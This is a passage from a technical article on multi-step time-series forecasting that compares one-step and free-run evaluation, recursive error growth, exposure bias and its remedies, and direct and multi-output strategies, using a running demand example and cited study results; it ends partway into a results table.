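A model can get the dynamics wrong and still have a small one-step error. Schoukens and Ljung give a minimal example. The true system is y(t) = y(t−1) + u(t) + C, where u is a known input and C a constant, and the model omits C. Its one-step error is always C, but its free-run error is C·t after t steps. If C is 0.05, the free-run error reaches 50 after 1,000 steps, while the one-step error is still 0.05.

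Wrong memory has a similar effect in the running example. Suppose one analyst estimates the memory coefficient as 0.8 and another as 1.0, when the truth is 0.9. A third gives up on lags and forecasts from past values of x alone, with the correct weights. Their mean squared errors at three horizons are:

| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 0.9 (correct) | 1.00 | 3.43 | 5.23 |
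| Memory 0.8 | 1.11 | 4.30 | 6.16 |
| Memory 1.0 | 1.11 | 5.43 | 24.97 |
| Past x only, no lag | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

One step ahead, the models with memory 0.8 and 1.0 tie, and both are close to the correct model. At 24 steps, the error with memory 1.0 is four times the error with 0.8, because the effect of past values never fades. The model with memory 1.0 is much more accurate than the model without lags at one step, but less accurate from the fifth step on. By the end of the day, it is far worse than predicting average demand.

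Frequent sampling hides these faults further. Aguirre (2019), in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, notes that even an unstable model, whose free run diverges, may show little sign of instability in its one-step predictions if the steps are short. If the supplier recorded demand every minute and the memory of 0.9 per hour were spread evenly over the minutes, neighboring readings would have a correlation of 0.998. Using the previous reading as the forecast would then score an R² above 0.99. Aguirre calls one-step predictions "close to useless for model validation", since even poor models can make accurate ones.

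The reversal occurs in trained neural networks. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied networks that predict the next state of a four-legged robot, 50 times a second, from recent states and motor commands. Singh trained one group by teacher forcing, in which the network always receives the true previous state, and another on its own predictions over eight steps. Each of ten recorded episodes served as test data once, which gave 20 test runs. A ratio above 1 in the table means the teacher-forced networks had the larger error.

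| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced error divided by the other group's error | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing looks 10% better than training on the model's own predictions one step ahead, but from step 29 it is worse than assuming that the robot stays in its last recorded state. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the models trained on their own predictions misplaced the robot by 0.51 meters on average, against 0.84 for teacher forcing, but assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave an error of only 0.45 meters. The recordings are simulated and cover one robot with one gait. The reversal also appeared in two of the three other network designs that Singh tried, but not in the third.

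Improving long forecasts can make one-step forecasts worse. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a fluid-simulation network on its own output. All of them reduced the error over long runs, but pushforward lost the most one-step accuracy. Scheduled sampling lost less and achieved similar long-run gains.

### Where the one-step score is the right one

For some users, the one-step error is the error they will experience. A supplier who forecasts only the next hour and has each reading in time should expect the MSE of 1.00 in the running example, and 4.33 would be far too pessimistic. Controllers often work this way. In predictive control, a controller plans its next actions from a model. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* that each new measurement of the vehicle's state restarts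 the prediction. Schoukens and Ljung advise against building a complex simulation model where a simple prediction model would do, though they warn that a good one-step predictor can fail completely in simulation.

If the readings arrive two hours late, the same hourly forecast has an error variance of 2.47 and an R² of 0.77, but a test table with an observed lag 1 would still give an R² of 0.905.

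A one-step score on held-out data is also a clean measure of one-step accuracy. The textbook section *One-step forecasts on test data* calls such forecasts "fair" because the analyst estimates the parameters from training data alone, even though each forecast uses all the test values before it. It recommends them partly because errors usually grow with the horizon, so an average over a long test period mixes errors of different sizes. In the running example, the day-ahead average of 4.33 combines variances from 1.00 to 5.23 and describes few of the 24 hours well.

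One-step errors also carry more information per row. With the correct model they are independent shocks, so if the shocks are normally distributed, 1,000 rows give an estimate of the MSE with a standard error of about 0.045. The 24 errors of a single midnight forecast share many shocks, so an analyst needs many forecast origins to estimate their average precisely.

One-step forecasts are simple to compute. The code in R-bloggers' *Variations on rolling forecasts* produces them for the whole test period in one pass of an already fitted model, but it needs a loop over forecast origins to predict five steps ahead. According to R-bloggers' *Out-of-sample one-step forecasts* (2013), people trained in machine learning compute one-step test errors much more often than statisticians do. Habit may therefore explain some of the one-step scores that readers mistake for long-range accuracy.

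### Choosing settings by the one-step score

Because it is cheap and precise, analysts use the one-step score to choose between settings, such as the number of lags or the point at which to stop training. This works when the model has the right form. In the running example, a model with memory a has a one-step MSE of

1 + 10.53 (0.9 − a)²,

which is lowest at a = 0.9, and 0.9 is also the best value at every longer horizon. Fitting by one-step error has a further advantage. For models that are linear in their parameters, Aguirre explains, it is a least-squares problem that is simple to solve, while fitting by free-run error is a harder search that may end at a poor solution. It works even for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting point ruin any long forecast, because a single step is too short for them to matter.

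Problems arise when no candidate model has the right form, as is usual with real data. Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, found that with limited data, fitting a model directly to errors several steps ahead can improve accuracy only if the model is misspecified and the series is non-stationary (its statistical behavior changes over time). Many economic series and demand series with a trend may meet both conditions. The best settings can then depend on the horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that links between neighboring values may dominate a one-step forecast but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. *Predictive, finite-sample model choice for time series under stationarity and non-stationarity* (2016) also argues that different models may suit the same data for different forecasting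 tasks, and cites Xia and Tong (2011), who choose models by their errors up to m steps ahead.

Choosing a model by its one-step error can lead to much larger errors in a free run. Ye and colleagues trained networks to predict a car's sideways movement in steps of a hundredth of a second. They used validation data to choose which saved version of each network to keep, either by its error one step ahead or by its error over 100 steps. For a network trained one step ahead, the two chosen versions had similar one-step errors in sideways speed, 0.0117 and 0.0123 meters per second. But in a free run through a 24-second test drive, the version chosen by one-step error misplaced the car by 76.9 meters, compared with 6.1 meters for the version chosen by 100-step error.

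Ye and colleagues averaged these figures over three training runs, but all of them come from one drive. For another network, the 100-step criterion gave more accurate positions but slightly less accurate sideways speeds. How a network was trained mattered more than which criterion was used to select the version. A network trained over 100 steps drifted by about 3 meters under every criterion. An adaptation of a rival model, Deep Dynamics, had less than half that network's one-step error but drifted by 22 to 36 meters.

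One-step error may be adequate for comparing small variations on one model but misleading for comparing different ways of training. Among 57 networks that Singh trained in different ways, the rank correlation between error at one step and error at 100 steps was −0.50, meaning that networks with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps. Among compressed copies of one network, made by rounding or deleting weights, the correlation was +0.89. Even for these copies, one-step error understated the damage from compression. Deleting 30% of the weights left 90% of a network's advantage over the last-state forecast at one step, but only 39% at 100 steps.

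An analyst can fit models by one-step error, which takes little compute, and choose among them by another criterion. *Grammar-based Representation and Identification of Dynamical Systems* (2018) estimates parameters by one-step error and then judges each model by both its one-step and its free-run error, because free-run error is more sensitive to mistakes in nonlinear models. The criterion used for choosing need not cover the whole horizon. Across the main group of 97 networks in Singh's experiments, the error eight steps ahead had a rank correlation of +0.84 with the error at 100 steps, compared with +0.32 for one-step error.

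## How does recursive forecasting work, and how do its errors grow?

A one-step model predicts only the next hour, but at midnight the supplier needs the next 24. Recursive forecasting runs the same model 24 times and treats each forecast as a reading in the runs that follow. Ben Taieb and colleagues call it the oldest and most intuitive strategy for this task. The procedure is:

1. Fit the one-step model to the training rows, which contain observed lags.
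2. Copy the recorded series, up to the forecast origin, into a working series.
3. Compute every lag and rolling feature for the next hour from the end of the working series, and look up that hour's exogenous inputs.
4. Run the model and append its forecast to the working series.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the forecast reaches the horizon H.

For a model f with d lags, step h of the forecast is

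ŷ(h) = f(z(h−1), …, z(h−d), x(h)),

where z(j) is the reading y(j) if j is 0 or less, and the forecast ŷ(j) otherwise. *Autoregressive Forecasting (Recursive Ensembles)*, a software guide, points out that a model needs this procedure only if one of its lags is shorter than the horizon.

### Rolling features change at every step

Rolling features need the most care, because their windows gradually fill with forecasts. Take an illustrative model that adds 0.5 times lag 1, 0.4 times the mean of the last three values, and x. If the readings at 10 p.m., 11 p.m. and midnight are 1, 3 and 2, the forecast runs as follows:

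| Hour | Values in the mean | Mean | Lag 1 | x | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 1, 3, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.80 |
| 2 a.m. | 3, 2, 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.80 | 0 | 2.44 |
| 3 a.m. | 2, 2.80, 2.44 | 2.41 | 2.44 | 0.5 | 2.69 |
| 4 a.m. | 2.80, 2.44, 2.69 | 2.64 | 2.69 | 0 | 2.40 |

The 2 a.m. mean combines two readings and a forecast, and the 4 a.m. mean contains only forecasts. If the analyst computes the whole column before the loop starts, its later cells will be empty in live use, but in a test table they will contain recorded values from after midnight, which is the leak described earlier.

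Forecasting libraries can handle the updating. By default, the mlforecast library predicts one step at a time and updates the features with its forecasts, according to Nixtla's support answer *I'd like to better understand how the lag transforms work*. Business Science's *Autoregressive Forecasting with Recursive* has a longer example in R, with lags 1 to 24 and a 12-value rolling mean that begins at lag 12. The target column is empty in the 24 future rows, and the recursive() function fills it with predictions. The rolling mean first includes a forecast in the 13th future row and consists entirely of forecasts by the 24th.

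Even with correct updating, forecasting differs from training because forecasts omit the shocks and so vary less than readings do. In the running example, a long free run has a standard deviation of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 for actual demand. A rolling standard deviation over a long window of forecasts would be about 30% too low, and a rolling maximum would usually be too low as well.

### Noise that nobody could predict

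Suppose that the model is exactly right and the forecaster knows x. Demand and its forecast then follow the same equation, except that the forecast has no shock:

y(h) = 0.9 y(h−1) + x(h) + e(h)

ŷ(h) = 0.9 ŷ(h−1) + x(h)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives a rule for the error, E(h) = y(h) − ŷ(h):

E(h) = 0.9 E(h−1) + e(h), with E(0) = 0.

Each hour's error is nine tenths of the previous error plus a new shock. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

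E(h) = e(h) + 0.9 e(h−1) + … + 0.9^(h−1) e(1).

The shocks are independent and have variance 1, so the variance of the error is the sum of the squared weights, which gives the formula used in the previous section:

1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81^(h−1) = (1 − 0.81^h)/0.19.

| Step h | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 1.00 | 1.81 | 3.78 | 5.23 | 5.26 |
| Typical error | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.94 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

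The error variance grows quickly at first and passes half its limit in the fourth hour. It then levels off, because old shocks fade about as fast as new ones arrive. No forecast made at midnight could be more accurate, since the error consists only of shocks that arrive after midnight.

How recursive errors grow depends on the series. For stable series such as the running example, the error variance has a ceiling. The unlimited or even exponential growth that people often describe occurs in other series. For a random walk, the variance keeps growing in proportion to h, and with a memory coefficient of 1.05 it grows exponentially, to 7.8 after six steps and 92 after 24.

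### Wrong coefficients

Now suppose that the analyst estimated the memory coefficient as 0.95 when the truth is 0.9. Let demand at midnight be 5 above its mean, with x at its mean of zero throughout. Both forecasts return towards the mean, but the one with the wrong coefficient does so too slowly:

| Step h | 1 | 6 | 13 | 24 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right forecast, 5 × 0.9^h | 4.50 | 2.66 | 1.27 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
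| Forecast with 0.95, 5 × 0.95^h | 4.75 | 3.68 | 2.57 | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 0.12 |

The gap is largest after about 13 hours and then shrinks, because both forecasts approach the mean. *The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) gives the general formula for a series without exogenous inputs. If φ is the true coefficient, δ is the error in its estimate and y is the last reading, the gap after h steps is φ^h y − (φ+δ)^h y. The forecast diverges exponentially only if the estimated coefficient is above 1, so Moreira is wrong to write that even a small error makes it do so over 365 daily steps. With an estimate of 1.01, a starting value of 5 would grow to about 189 after 365 steps.

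A one-step test would barely reveal this mistake, as with the wrong coefficients compared earlier. Averaged over many forecast origins, with x varying as usual, the wrong model's mean squared error is 1.03 at one step, against 1.00 for the correct model, and 6.84 at 24 steps, against 5.23.

Such a large mistake is unlikely if the model has the right form and enough data. In the running example, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.003 with a year of hourly records, and 0.05 with only about 38 hours. With a long record, a wrong coefficient is more likely to result from a change in the series or the lack of an important input in the model.

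Moreira argues that recursive errors grow more with finer time steps, since a one-year forecast takes 12 monthly steps but 365 daily ones. The test used 13 years of Portuguese public contracts for IT services and measured the percentage error in the total for the test period. ARIMAX, an autoregressive model with an exogenous input, had an error of 13.6% with annual data, 20.7% with monthly data and 32.6% with daily data. A regression on time alone, which doesn't use its own forecasts as inputs, stayed at 16% to 17%.

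But other models with lags improved on daily data. An LSTM's error fell from 19.7% with monthly data to 4.4% with daily data. The daily series has 4,754 values and the annual one has 13, so changing the frequency also changes how much data each model can learn from. Moreira treats the LSTM as recursive but does not explain how the code filled its lags in the test period. The LSTM's daily R² was 0.66, well above that of every other model whose daily score Moreira discusses. That would be easier to understand if the lags were observed values rather than forecasts. The study covers one series and trains the neural networks with a single random seed.

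### Is recursive forecasting biased and direct forecasting variable?

A common saying is that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, while direct forecasts, which come from a separate model for each horizon, have low bias and high variance. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, question this. They divide the expected squared error on new data into three parts:

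expected error = noise + structural gap + estimation variance.

The noise is the unavoidable error. The structural gap, which is the "bias" in the saying, is the extra error that the best model of a given form would still make with unlimited data. Estimation variance is the error from fitting the model to a limited sample.

For linear models, they show that recursion need not create a structural gap. Take a one-step model with two lags, ŷ(1) = b₁y(0) + b₂y(−1). Using it twice gives

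ŷ(2) = (b₁² + b₂) y(0) + b₁b₂ y(−1).

A direct two-step model has the form c₁y(0) + c₂y(−1). Matching its weights to those of the recursive two-step forecast gives b₂ = c₁ − b₁² and then the cubic equation b₁³ − c₁b₁ + c₂ = 0, which always has a real solution. Every direct model of this form therefore has a recursive model that gives the same two-step forecast.

The proof covers two lags and two steps and does not extend to every linear model. With a single lag, the recursive two-step weight is b², which cannot be negative. If demand two hours ahead tended to have the opposite sign to demand now, a direct model could represent this but a recursive one could not. The proof also shows only that a matching recursive model exists. Fitting the model to minimize one-step error may produce a different one, especially when the model omits something important.

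For nonlinear models, either recursive or direct forecasting can be more accurate. If the one-step model also contains the product y(0)y(−1), using it twice produces terms in y(0)² and y(0)²y(−1) that a direct model of the same form lacks. The recursive formula has five terms, but only three coefficients determine their weights, so the weights can't vary freely. In a simulation with randomly drawn tasks, the recursive models came closer to the truth on average, but the design favored them because each task had six terms, including the five that recursion produces.

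Green and colleagues also show that recursion multiplies the one-step estimation variance by a factor that depends on the model and the horizon. In the running example, the forecast gives the midnight reading a weight of a^h, so a small error in a is multiplied by h × a^(h−1) in that weight. At a = 0.9, this multiplier peaks at 3.9 after nine or ten hours. The variance of the weight is then 15 times the variance of the estimate of a, falling to 4.5 times by hour 24. Contrary to the saying, recursion can therefore have low bias and high variance.

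Errors in the readings themselves complicate matters. The paper gives formulas for a series with two lags, a and γ, with shocks of variance σs² and measurement errors of variance σe²:

one step: σs² + (1 + a² + γ²) σe²

two steps: (1 + a²) σs² + [1 + (a² + γ)² + (aγ)²] σe².

With a = 0.9, γ = 0 and perfect meters, these formulas give the 1.00 and 1.81 derived above. With a = 0.5, γ = −0.8 and both variances equal to 1, they give 2.89 and 2.71, so the two-step forecast is more accurate than the one-step forecast. This can happen because the formulas use only two noisy readings. With the best use of the full history, a two-step forecast could never be more accurate than a one-step forecast. In the simulations, direct forecasting tended to do better when measurement errors were large, and recursion tended to do better when shocks were large.

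The evidence from real data is limited. On ETTm1, a dataset of electricity transformer records, the recursive network had lower average error than the direct one but varied more across the 50 training runs. The forecasts covered only two steps, and the networks had a single hidden layer of two units. The recursive network was also trained on its two-step error, whereas most recursive forecasters are trained on one-step error. The paper gives good reason to doubt the saying as a general rule, but it does not show that ordinary one-step training has low bias over long horizons.

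### Inputs unlike the training data

A model trained on actual readings may perform badly when its inputs are its own forecasts, even if it had plenty of training data. Forecasters call this exposure bias. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) explains that an early mistake becomes an input and may lead the model into situations absent from its training. The next output is then likely to be worse, which makes the following input even less like the training data.

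A correct linear model avoids this problem in the running example, because the same straight-line relationship holds for every input. Flexible models such as neural networks have no such guarantee. Curved relationships cause a separate error, because a forecast is an average of the possible values. If the forecast is 2 with an error variance of 1, a model that squares its input returns 4, but the squares of the actual values average 5.

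Exposure bias is usually explained as a shift in the data, where the model learns from one kind of input and then receives another. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, argue that one-step training can also fail to determine the recursive forecasts. Suppose that feeding the best one-step predictor its own forecast gives it an input that never occurs among the readings. Other predictors can then have the same one-step error and still give different two-step forecasts. The proof changes the predictor only for inputs that never occur in the data, so the one-step error stays the same.

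This theorem allows predictors of any shape, but the data that determine a linear model's coefficients also determine its recursive forecasts. The gap matters for flexible models, whose behavior away from the training data depends on how they are designed and fitted.

A more surprising difficulty arises when a self-generated input does occur in the data but means something different there. In the paper's example, each value repeats the one three steps earlier, and the model receives only the two latest values:

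| Two latest values, newest first | Value before them | True next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (readings) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 (readings) | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 (readings) | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 (the 0 is a forecast) | 1 | 1 |

When the latest values are 1 and 1, the next value may be 1 or −1, and the best single forecast is their average, 0. Feeding this back gives the input 0, 1. If the 0 is an observed value, the next value is −1, but if it is a forecast, the right answer is 1. The same input therefore needs two different outputs, and more training on self-generated inputs cannot solve this. Marking which values are forecasts solves it. Green and colleagues call this information provenance, and they prove that the best predictor with such marks is never worse than the best one without them.

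They tested the argument on Mackey–Glass, a simulated chaotic series, and on two real datasets, ETTh1 (electricity transformer records) and Weather. Small networks received the last 20 values and forecast the next 20 recursively. As the forecast went further, a simple classifier became better at telling true values from the networks' own predictions, most clearly on ETTh1 and only weakly on Weather. The inputs therefore change during a recursive forecast.

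In a second test, they kept a network's self-generated inputs fixed and trained new networks to predict the next true value from them. The new networks often matched or beat the original on Mackey–Glass and Weather, but did much worse on ETTh1. If unfamiliar inputs were the whole problem, training on them should have helped more consistently. Marking which inputs were forecasts helped little. These results are compatible with the theory, but the paper acknowledges that its experiments on real data do not isolate the effect of the clash between inputs.

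### When the model predicts changes

Forecasters often train a model on the change from one step to the next, because changes may behave more regularly than a series with a trend. To recover the level, they add the predicted changes to the last reading:

ŷ(h) = y(0) + Δŷ(1) + … + Δŷ(h).

Every mistake in a predicted change then remains in the level for the rest of the forecast. If the mistakes are independent with variance σ², the level error after h steps has variance hσ², as for a random walk. A constant bias adds up faster. With σ = 1 and a bias of 0.05 per step, after 336 steps the random part of the level error has a standard deviation of 18.3 and the accumulated bias is 16.8. One step ahead, the same bias raises the mean squared error only from 1 to 1.0025.

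*Leaky-Integrator Reconstruction* (Yang, 2026) tested recursive forecasting on 20 series, including exchange rates, cryptocurrency prices, weather and road traffic. Yang trained nine types of model to predict the next change from the previous 96, then used them to forecast 336 steps recursively. The error is the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the training data. Yang also tried a "leaky" sum, which multiplies the running total of changes by 0.9 at each step before adding the next change.

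| Model | Ordinary sum | Leaky sum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 0.80 | 0.80 (no leak applied) |
| DLinear, a simple linear network | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Basic neural network | 1.56 | 0.90 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | 3.80 | 0.97 |

To test whether feedback was the cause, Yang had three of the networks predict every change from the recorded past, then added up the changes as before. The average error was 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the recursive forecasts. Recorded inputs did not help, so the summing must have caused most of the problem. An analyst who predicts changes therefore has to check how the test code rebuilds the level. Adding each predicted change to the previous recorded value gives a one-step score, which leaves out the accumulated error.

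With the leaky sum, the variance from independent mistakes cannot exceed σ²/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26σ², the same ceiling as in the running example. However, the sum also shrinks real changes. If a series rises by 1 at every step and the model predicts this perfectly, the leaky forecast levels off at 10 above the last reading, while the series rises to 336 above it. The leak also increased the error of the linear model by 9.3% and that of the basic neural network by 11% over 24 steps.

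The leaky networks were still less accurate than the plain linear model. Yang found that stronger damping made little difference, and with full damping the forecast is just the last reading plus one predicted change. Much of the improvement may therefore come from keeping forecasts near the last reading. The networks were small, and most figures come from one training run. The Transformer's 3.80 is especially uncertain because its error had a standard deviation of 5.4 over three runs.

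### Remedies and their price

No remedy can remove the unpredictable noise, short of waiting for newer readings. The methods below address wrong coefficients and unfamiliar inputs.

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, gradually replaces the true values in a network's training inputs with the network's own predictions. At each step in a training sequence, the program randomly feeds the network either the true previous value or its own prediction of that value. It nearly always uses the true value at first, then does so less often as training proceeds. Bengio and colleagues worked with words, and on a standard image-captioning test their method raised one quality score from 89.5 to 92.1. Using the network's own predictions from the start cut the score to 49.7, because an untrained network produces useless inputs.

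*Flipped Classroom* (2022) applies the same choice to numerical forecasting. The survey *Machine Learning for Spatiotemporal Sequence Forecasting* (2018) describes the method as a smooth move from one-step to multi-step training. It also notes a flaw in the original version, which treats the network's own predictions as constants, so training ignores how changing the parameters would alter those predictions.

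The 2026 paper by Green and colleagues compares scheduled sampling with ordinary one-step training (teacher forcing). The table gives the recursive error relative to teacher forcing, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Series and part of the forecast | Scheduled sampling | Scheduled sampling with marked forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, early steps | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| ETTh1, late steps | 1.06 | 0.96 |
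| Mackey–Glass, early steps | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Mackey–Glass, late steps | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Weather, early steps | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Weather, late steps | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Plain scheduled sampling helped on the simulated series and hurt on ETTh1. Marking the forecasts reversed the harm on ETTh1, but the results varied widely over the five training runs. The late ETTh1 figure was 0.96 with a spread of 0.13, which is consistent with no improvement.

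A more thorough approach is to train on rollouts, where the program runs the network on its own output for several steps and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error over all of them. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which also tests a model of a robot's movements, found the same pattern as Singh. Teacher forcing was more accurate at the first step, but the advantage of training on rollouts then grew steadily up to 368 steps. The test data were only four independent recordings of 400 steps each.

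Longer training rollouts do not always reduce error. *Autoregressive deep learning for real-time simulation of soft tissue dynamics during virtual neurosurgery* (2026) varied only the length of the training window and got the lowest errors with windows of four and five steps. Introducing rollouts gradually can limit the harm they do to short forecasts. In *Small Models, Strong Priors*, scheduled sampling did this with eight-step rollouts by lowering the share of true inputs from 100% to 10% during training. Another method in that study gives later steps little weight until the network predicts the earlier ones well.

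Forecasting several hours at a time reduces how often forecasts become inputs. If the supplier's model predicts six hours per run, a day takes four runs, and only three of them use earlier forecasts. A one-step model uses earlier forecasts in 23 of its 24 runs. The noise at each hour is the same either way.

*AROpt* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) combines chunks with rollout training. Its networks predict 96 steps at a time, and the training objective includes the errors of later chunks, with each chunk weighted half as much as the one before. On household and business electricity use, one of the networks, iInformer, had a mean squared error of 0.229 over eight chunks (768 steps), compared with 0.255 for a conventionally trained version that predicted 720 steps at once. A 720-step version with the new training had a lower error still, 0.203, so the main benefit of chunks is that one model can serve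 many horizons.

The method needs eight runs of the network instead of one, and it does not suit every network design. On weather data, it raised the 96-step error of one older network from 0.182 to 0.505. Part of the training also weakens the adjustment when a chunk has a smaller error than the one before it, on the assumption that recursive errors should grow. Li and colleagues describe this growth as a rough tendency, and the two-lag example with measurement errors above shows that a later forecast can legitimately be better than an earlier one.

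A separate model can correct a forecaster's errors while leaving the forecaster unchanged. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, first measured how much recursion increases the error when a network predicts 96 steps at a time. For one network on ETTh1, using its own forecasts as inputs raised the error by up to 28.8% compared with using recorded values. They then trained a small second network to predict the forecaster's errors from its inputs and forecasts, with separate corrections for the slow trend and the faster seasonal movements. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the correction is applied.

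The second network must learn from data that was not used to fit the forecaster, since the forecaster's errors on its own training data would be unrealistically small. Nguyen and colleagues used the validation period, a tenth of each series, although they had also used it to choose the best version of the forecaster. Training the second network took about one minute, compared with ten for the forecaster.

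Averaged over several forecasters, the correction lowered the mean squared error by 2.3% on seven common benchmarks and by 10.1% on three other series. The second average is high largely because of a series of US births, where the error fell by 21%. Most results come from a single run. But the correction raised one network's error on exchange rates from 0.388 to 0.421 and worsened the 96-step forecast on another transformer series. That forecast consists of a single chunk, so it had no recursive error to correct.

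## Can a model forecast many steps ahead without feeding on its own output?

Recursive forecasting reuses its own output because its one-step model needs lags shorter than the horizon. A supplier forecasting at midnight can avoid this by building models that use only readings already on file. A long-lag model uses only lags at least as long as the horizon, such as lag 24 for a 24-hour forecast. Direct forecasting uses 24 models, one for each hour ahead. A multi-output model returns all 24 forecasts at once.

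Every lag in these designs satisfies k ≥ h, so the analyst can fill the whole test table with observed values before running the model. The score therefore measures multi-step accuracy for forecasts issued once a day at midnight.

### Which readings each design uses

Suppose that every model takes three past readings. Counting hours from midnight, the inputs for three of the 24 forecasts are:

| Hour to forecast | Recursive | Long-lag (24, 25, 26) | Direct and multi-output |
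|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | y(0), y(−1), y(−2) | y(−23), y(−24), y(−25) | y(0), y(−1), y(−2) |
| 5 a.m. | ŷ(4), ŷ(3), ŷ(2) | y(−19), y(−20), y(−21) | y(0), y(−1), y(−2) |
| Next midnight | ŷ(23), ŷ(22), ŷ(21) | y(0), y(−1), y(−2) | y(0), y(−1), y(−2) |

The long-lag model uses readings from the same part of the previous day, so its forecast for 1 a.m. leaves out 23 newer readings. The direct and multi-output designs always use the three newest readings.

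The training rows differ in the same way. The table below assumes a year of hourly records (8,760 readings). In its last two rows, t is the forecast origin.

| Design | Models | Inputs in a training row | Target | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | y(t−1), y(t−2), y(t−3) | y(t) | 8,757 |
| Long-lag | 1 | y(t−24), y(t−25), y(t−26) | y(t) | 8,734 |
| Direct | 24 | y(t), y(t−1), y(t−2) | y(t+h), with h fixed for each model | 8,734 per model |
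| Multi-output | 1 | y(t), y(t−1), y(t−2) | y(t+1) to y(t+24) | 8,734 |

The direct models for short horizons could train on a few more rows, but Ben Taieb and colleagues give every model the same forecast origins, the last of which is H steps before the end of the training data. This also keeps test-period values out of the training targets.

### The price of long lags

In the running example, applying the equation 24 times expresses demand in terms of lag 24:

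y(t) = 0.9^24 y(t−24) + [x(t) + 0.9 x(t−1) + … + 0.9^23 x(t−23)] + [e(t) + 0.9 e(t−1) + … + 0.9^23 e(t−23)].

A forecaster who knows x can compute everything except the last bracket, which has a variance of 5.23. Because the lag is always 24 hours, the error variance is 5.23 at every step, even for 1 a.m. A direct model that uses the midnight reading has the same error variance as a correct recursive model. The analyst can also compromise by using lag 6 for the first six hours, lag 12 for the next six, and so on.

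| Step h | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading at the origin | 1.00 | 3.78 | 4.84 | 5.23 | 4.33 |
| Lag 6, 12, 18 or 24, by hour | 3.78 | 3.78 | 4.84 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| Lag 24 throughout | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 |

The long-lag model's average error variance is 21% higher, and R² falls from 0.59 to 0.50. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the early hours. For a week-long forecast, a model with lag 168 throughout would have an error variance of 5.26, compared with an average of 5.13 using the latest reading. The difference is under 3% because the midnight reading is of little help in predicting most of the week.

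These figures assume the model receives x for all of the last 24 hours. A model with lag 1 needs only the current x, because the previous reading already reflects earlier weather. If the analyst replaces lag 1 with lag 24 and keeps only the current x, the error variance rises to 9.46 and R² drops to 0.10.

The running example has no daily cycle, which makes lag 24 look worse than it often is. Real demand at 5 a.m. tends to resemble demand at 5 a.m. the day before, and in a strongly cyclical series that earlier reading may be more useful than the one from midnight.

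### Choosing the lag by lead time

A single model can use different lags for near and distant hours. Open Climate Fix's *XGBoost Forecaster API* documents a program that forecasts power flows at British electricity substations for the next 14 days in half-hour steps. The model is a set of decision trees, and its only lagged power reading comes from the same time of day and the same weekday in an earlier week. The program picks the most recent such reading that would have arrived in time. It assumes that readings arrive 24 hours late, so the lag in days is

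7 × ceil((lead time + 1)/7),

where "ceil" means rounding up and the lead time, also in days, is the distance from the start of the weather forecast to the predicted time.

| Lead time | Lag |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 days | 7 days |
| More than 6 and up to 13 days | 14 days |
| More than 13 and up to 14 days | 21 days |

The formula in the overview at the top of the documentation leaves out the extra day of delay, but the code includes it. With that formula, a forecast six and a half days ahead would use a reading from half a day before the origin, which would not yet have arrived.

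The training table repeats each power reading for every stored weather forecast that covers it, with the lead time as an input column. One model, instead of 672 separate ones, can therefore rely less on the weather forecast as the lead time grows. The drawback is that short forecasts use older readings than they need to. For a forecast two hours ahead, the program still uses last week's readings, although those from two days ago would be available.

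### Separate models or one model with many outputs

Separate direct models make their forecasts independently. Ben Taieb and colleagues point out that when the best forecast is a smooth trend, these models may produce a broken curve because each has its own estimation errors. A multi-output model is meant to preserve the links between neighboring hours.

With ordinary least squares, fitting one model with 24 outputs is the same as fitting 24 separate regressions, because each output has its own weights and the total squared error is the sum of the outputs' errors. The two designs differ only when the outputs share something, such as the hidden layers of a neural network.

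In 2011 Ben Taieb and colleagues compared the strategies on data from the NN5 forecasting competition, 111 daily series of cash withdrawals from British ATMs. Each series had 735 days, and the task was to forecast the next 56. For every strategy they used a nearest-neighbor method, which searches the past for stretches that resemble the latest days and averages what followed them. The direct version chooses the number of neighbors separately for each of the 56 days, while the multi-output version chooses one number for all of them. The multi-output forecast is therefore an average of complete 56-day stretches that occurred in the past.

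They scored forecasts by the absolute error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the true value. The results for the competition's final 56 days, using forecasts averaged over different numbers of neighbors, were:

| Preparation of the data | Recursive | Direct | Multi-output |
|---|---|---|---|
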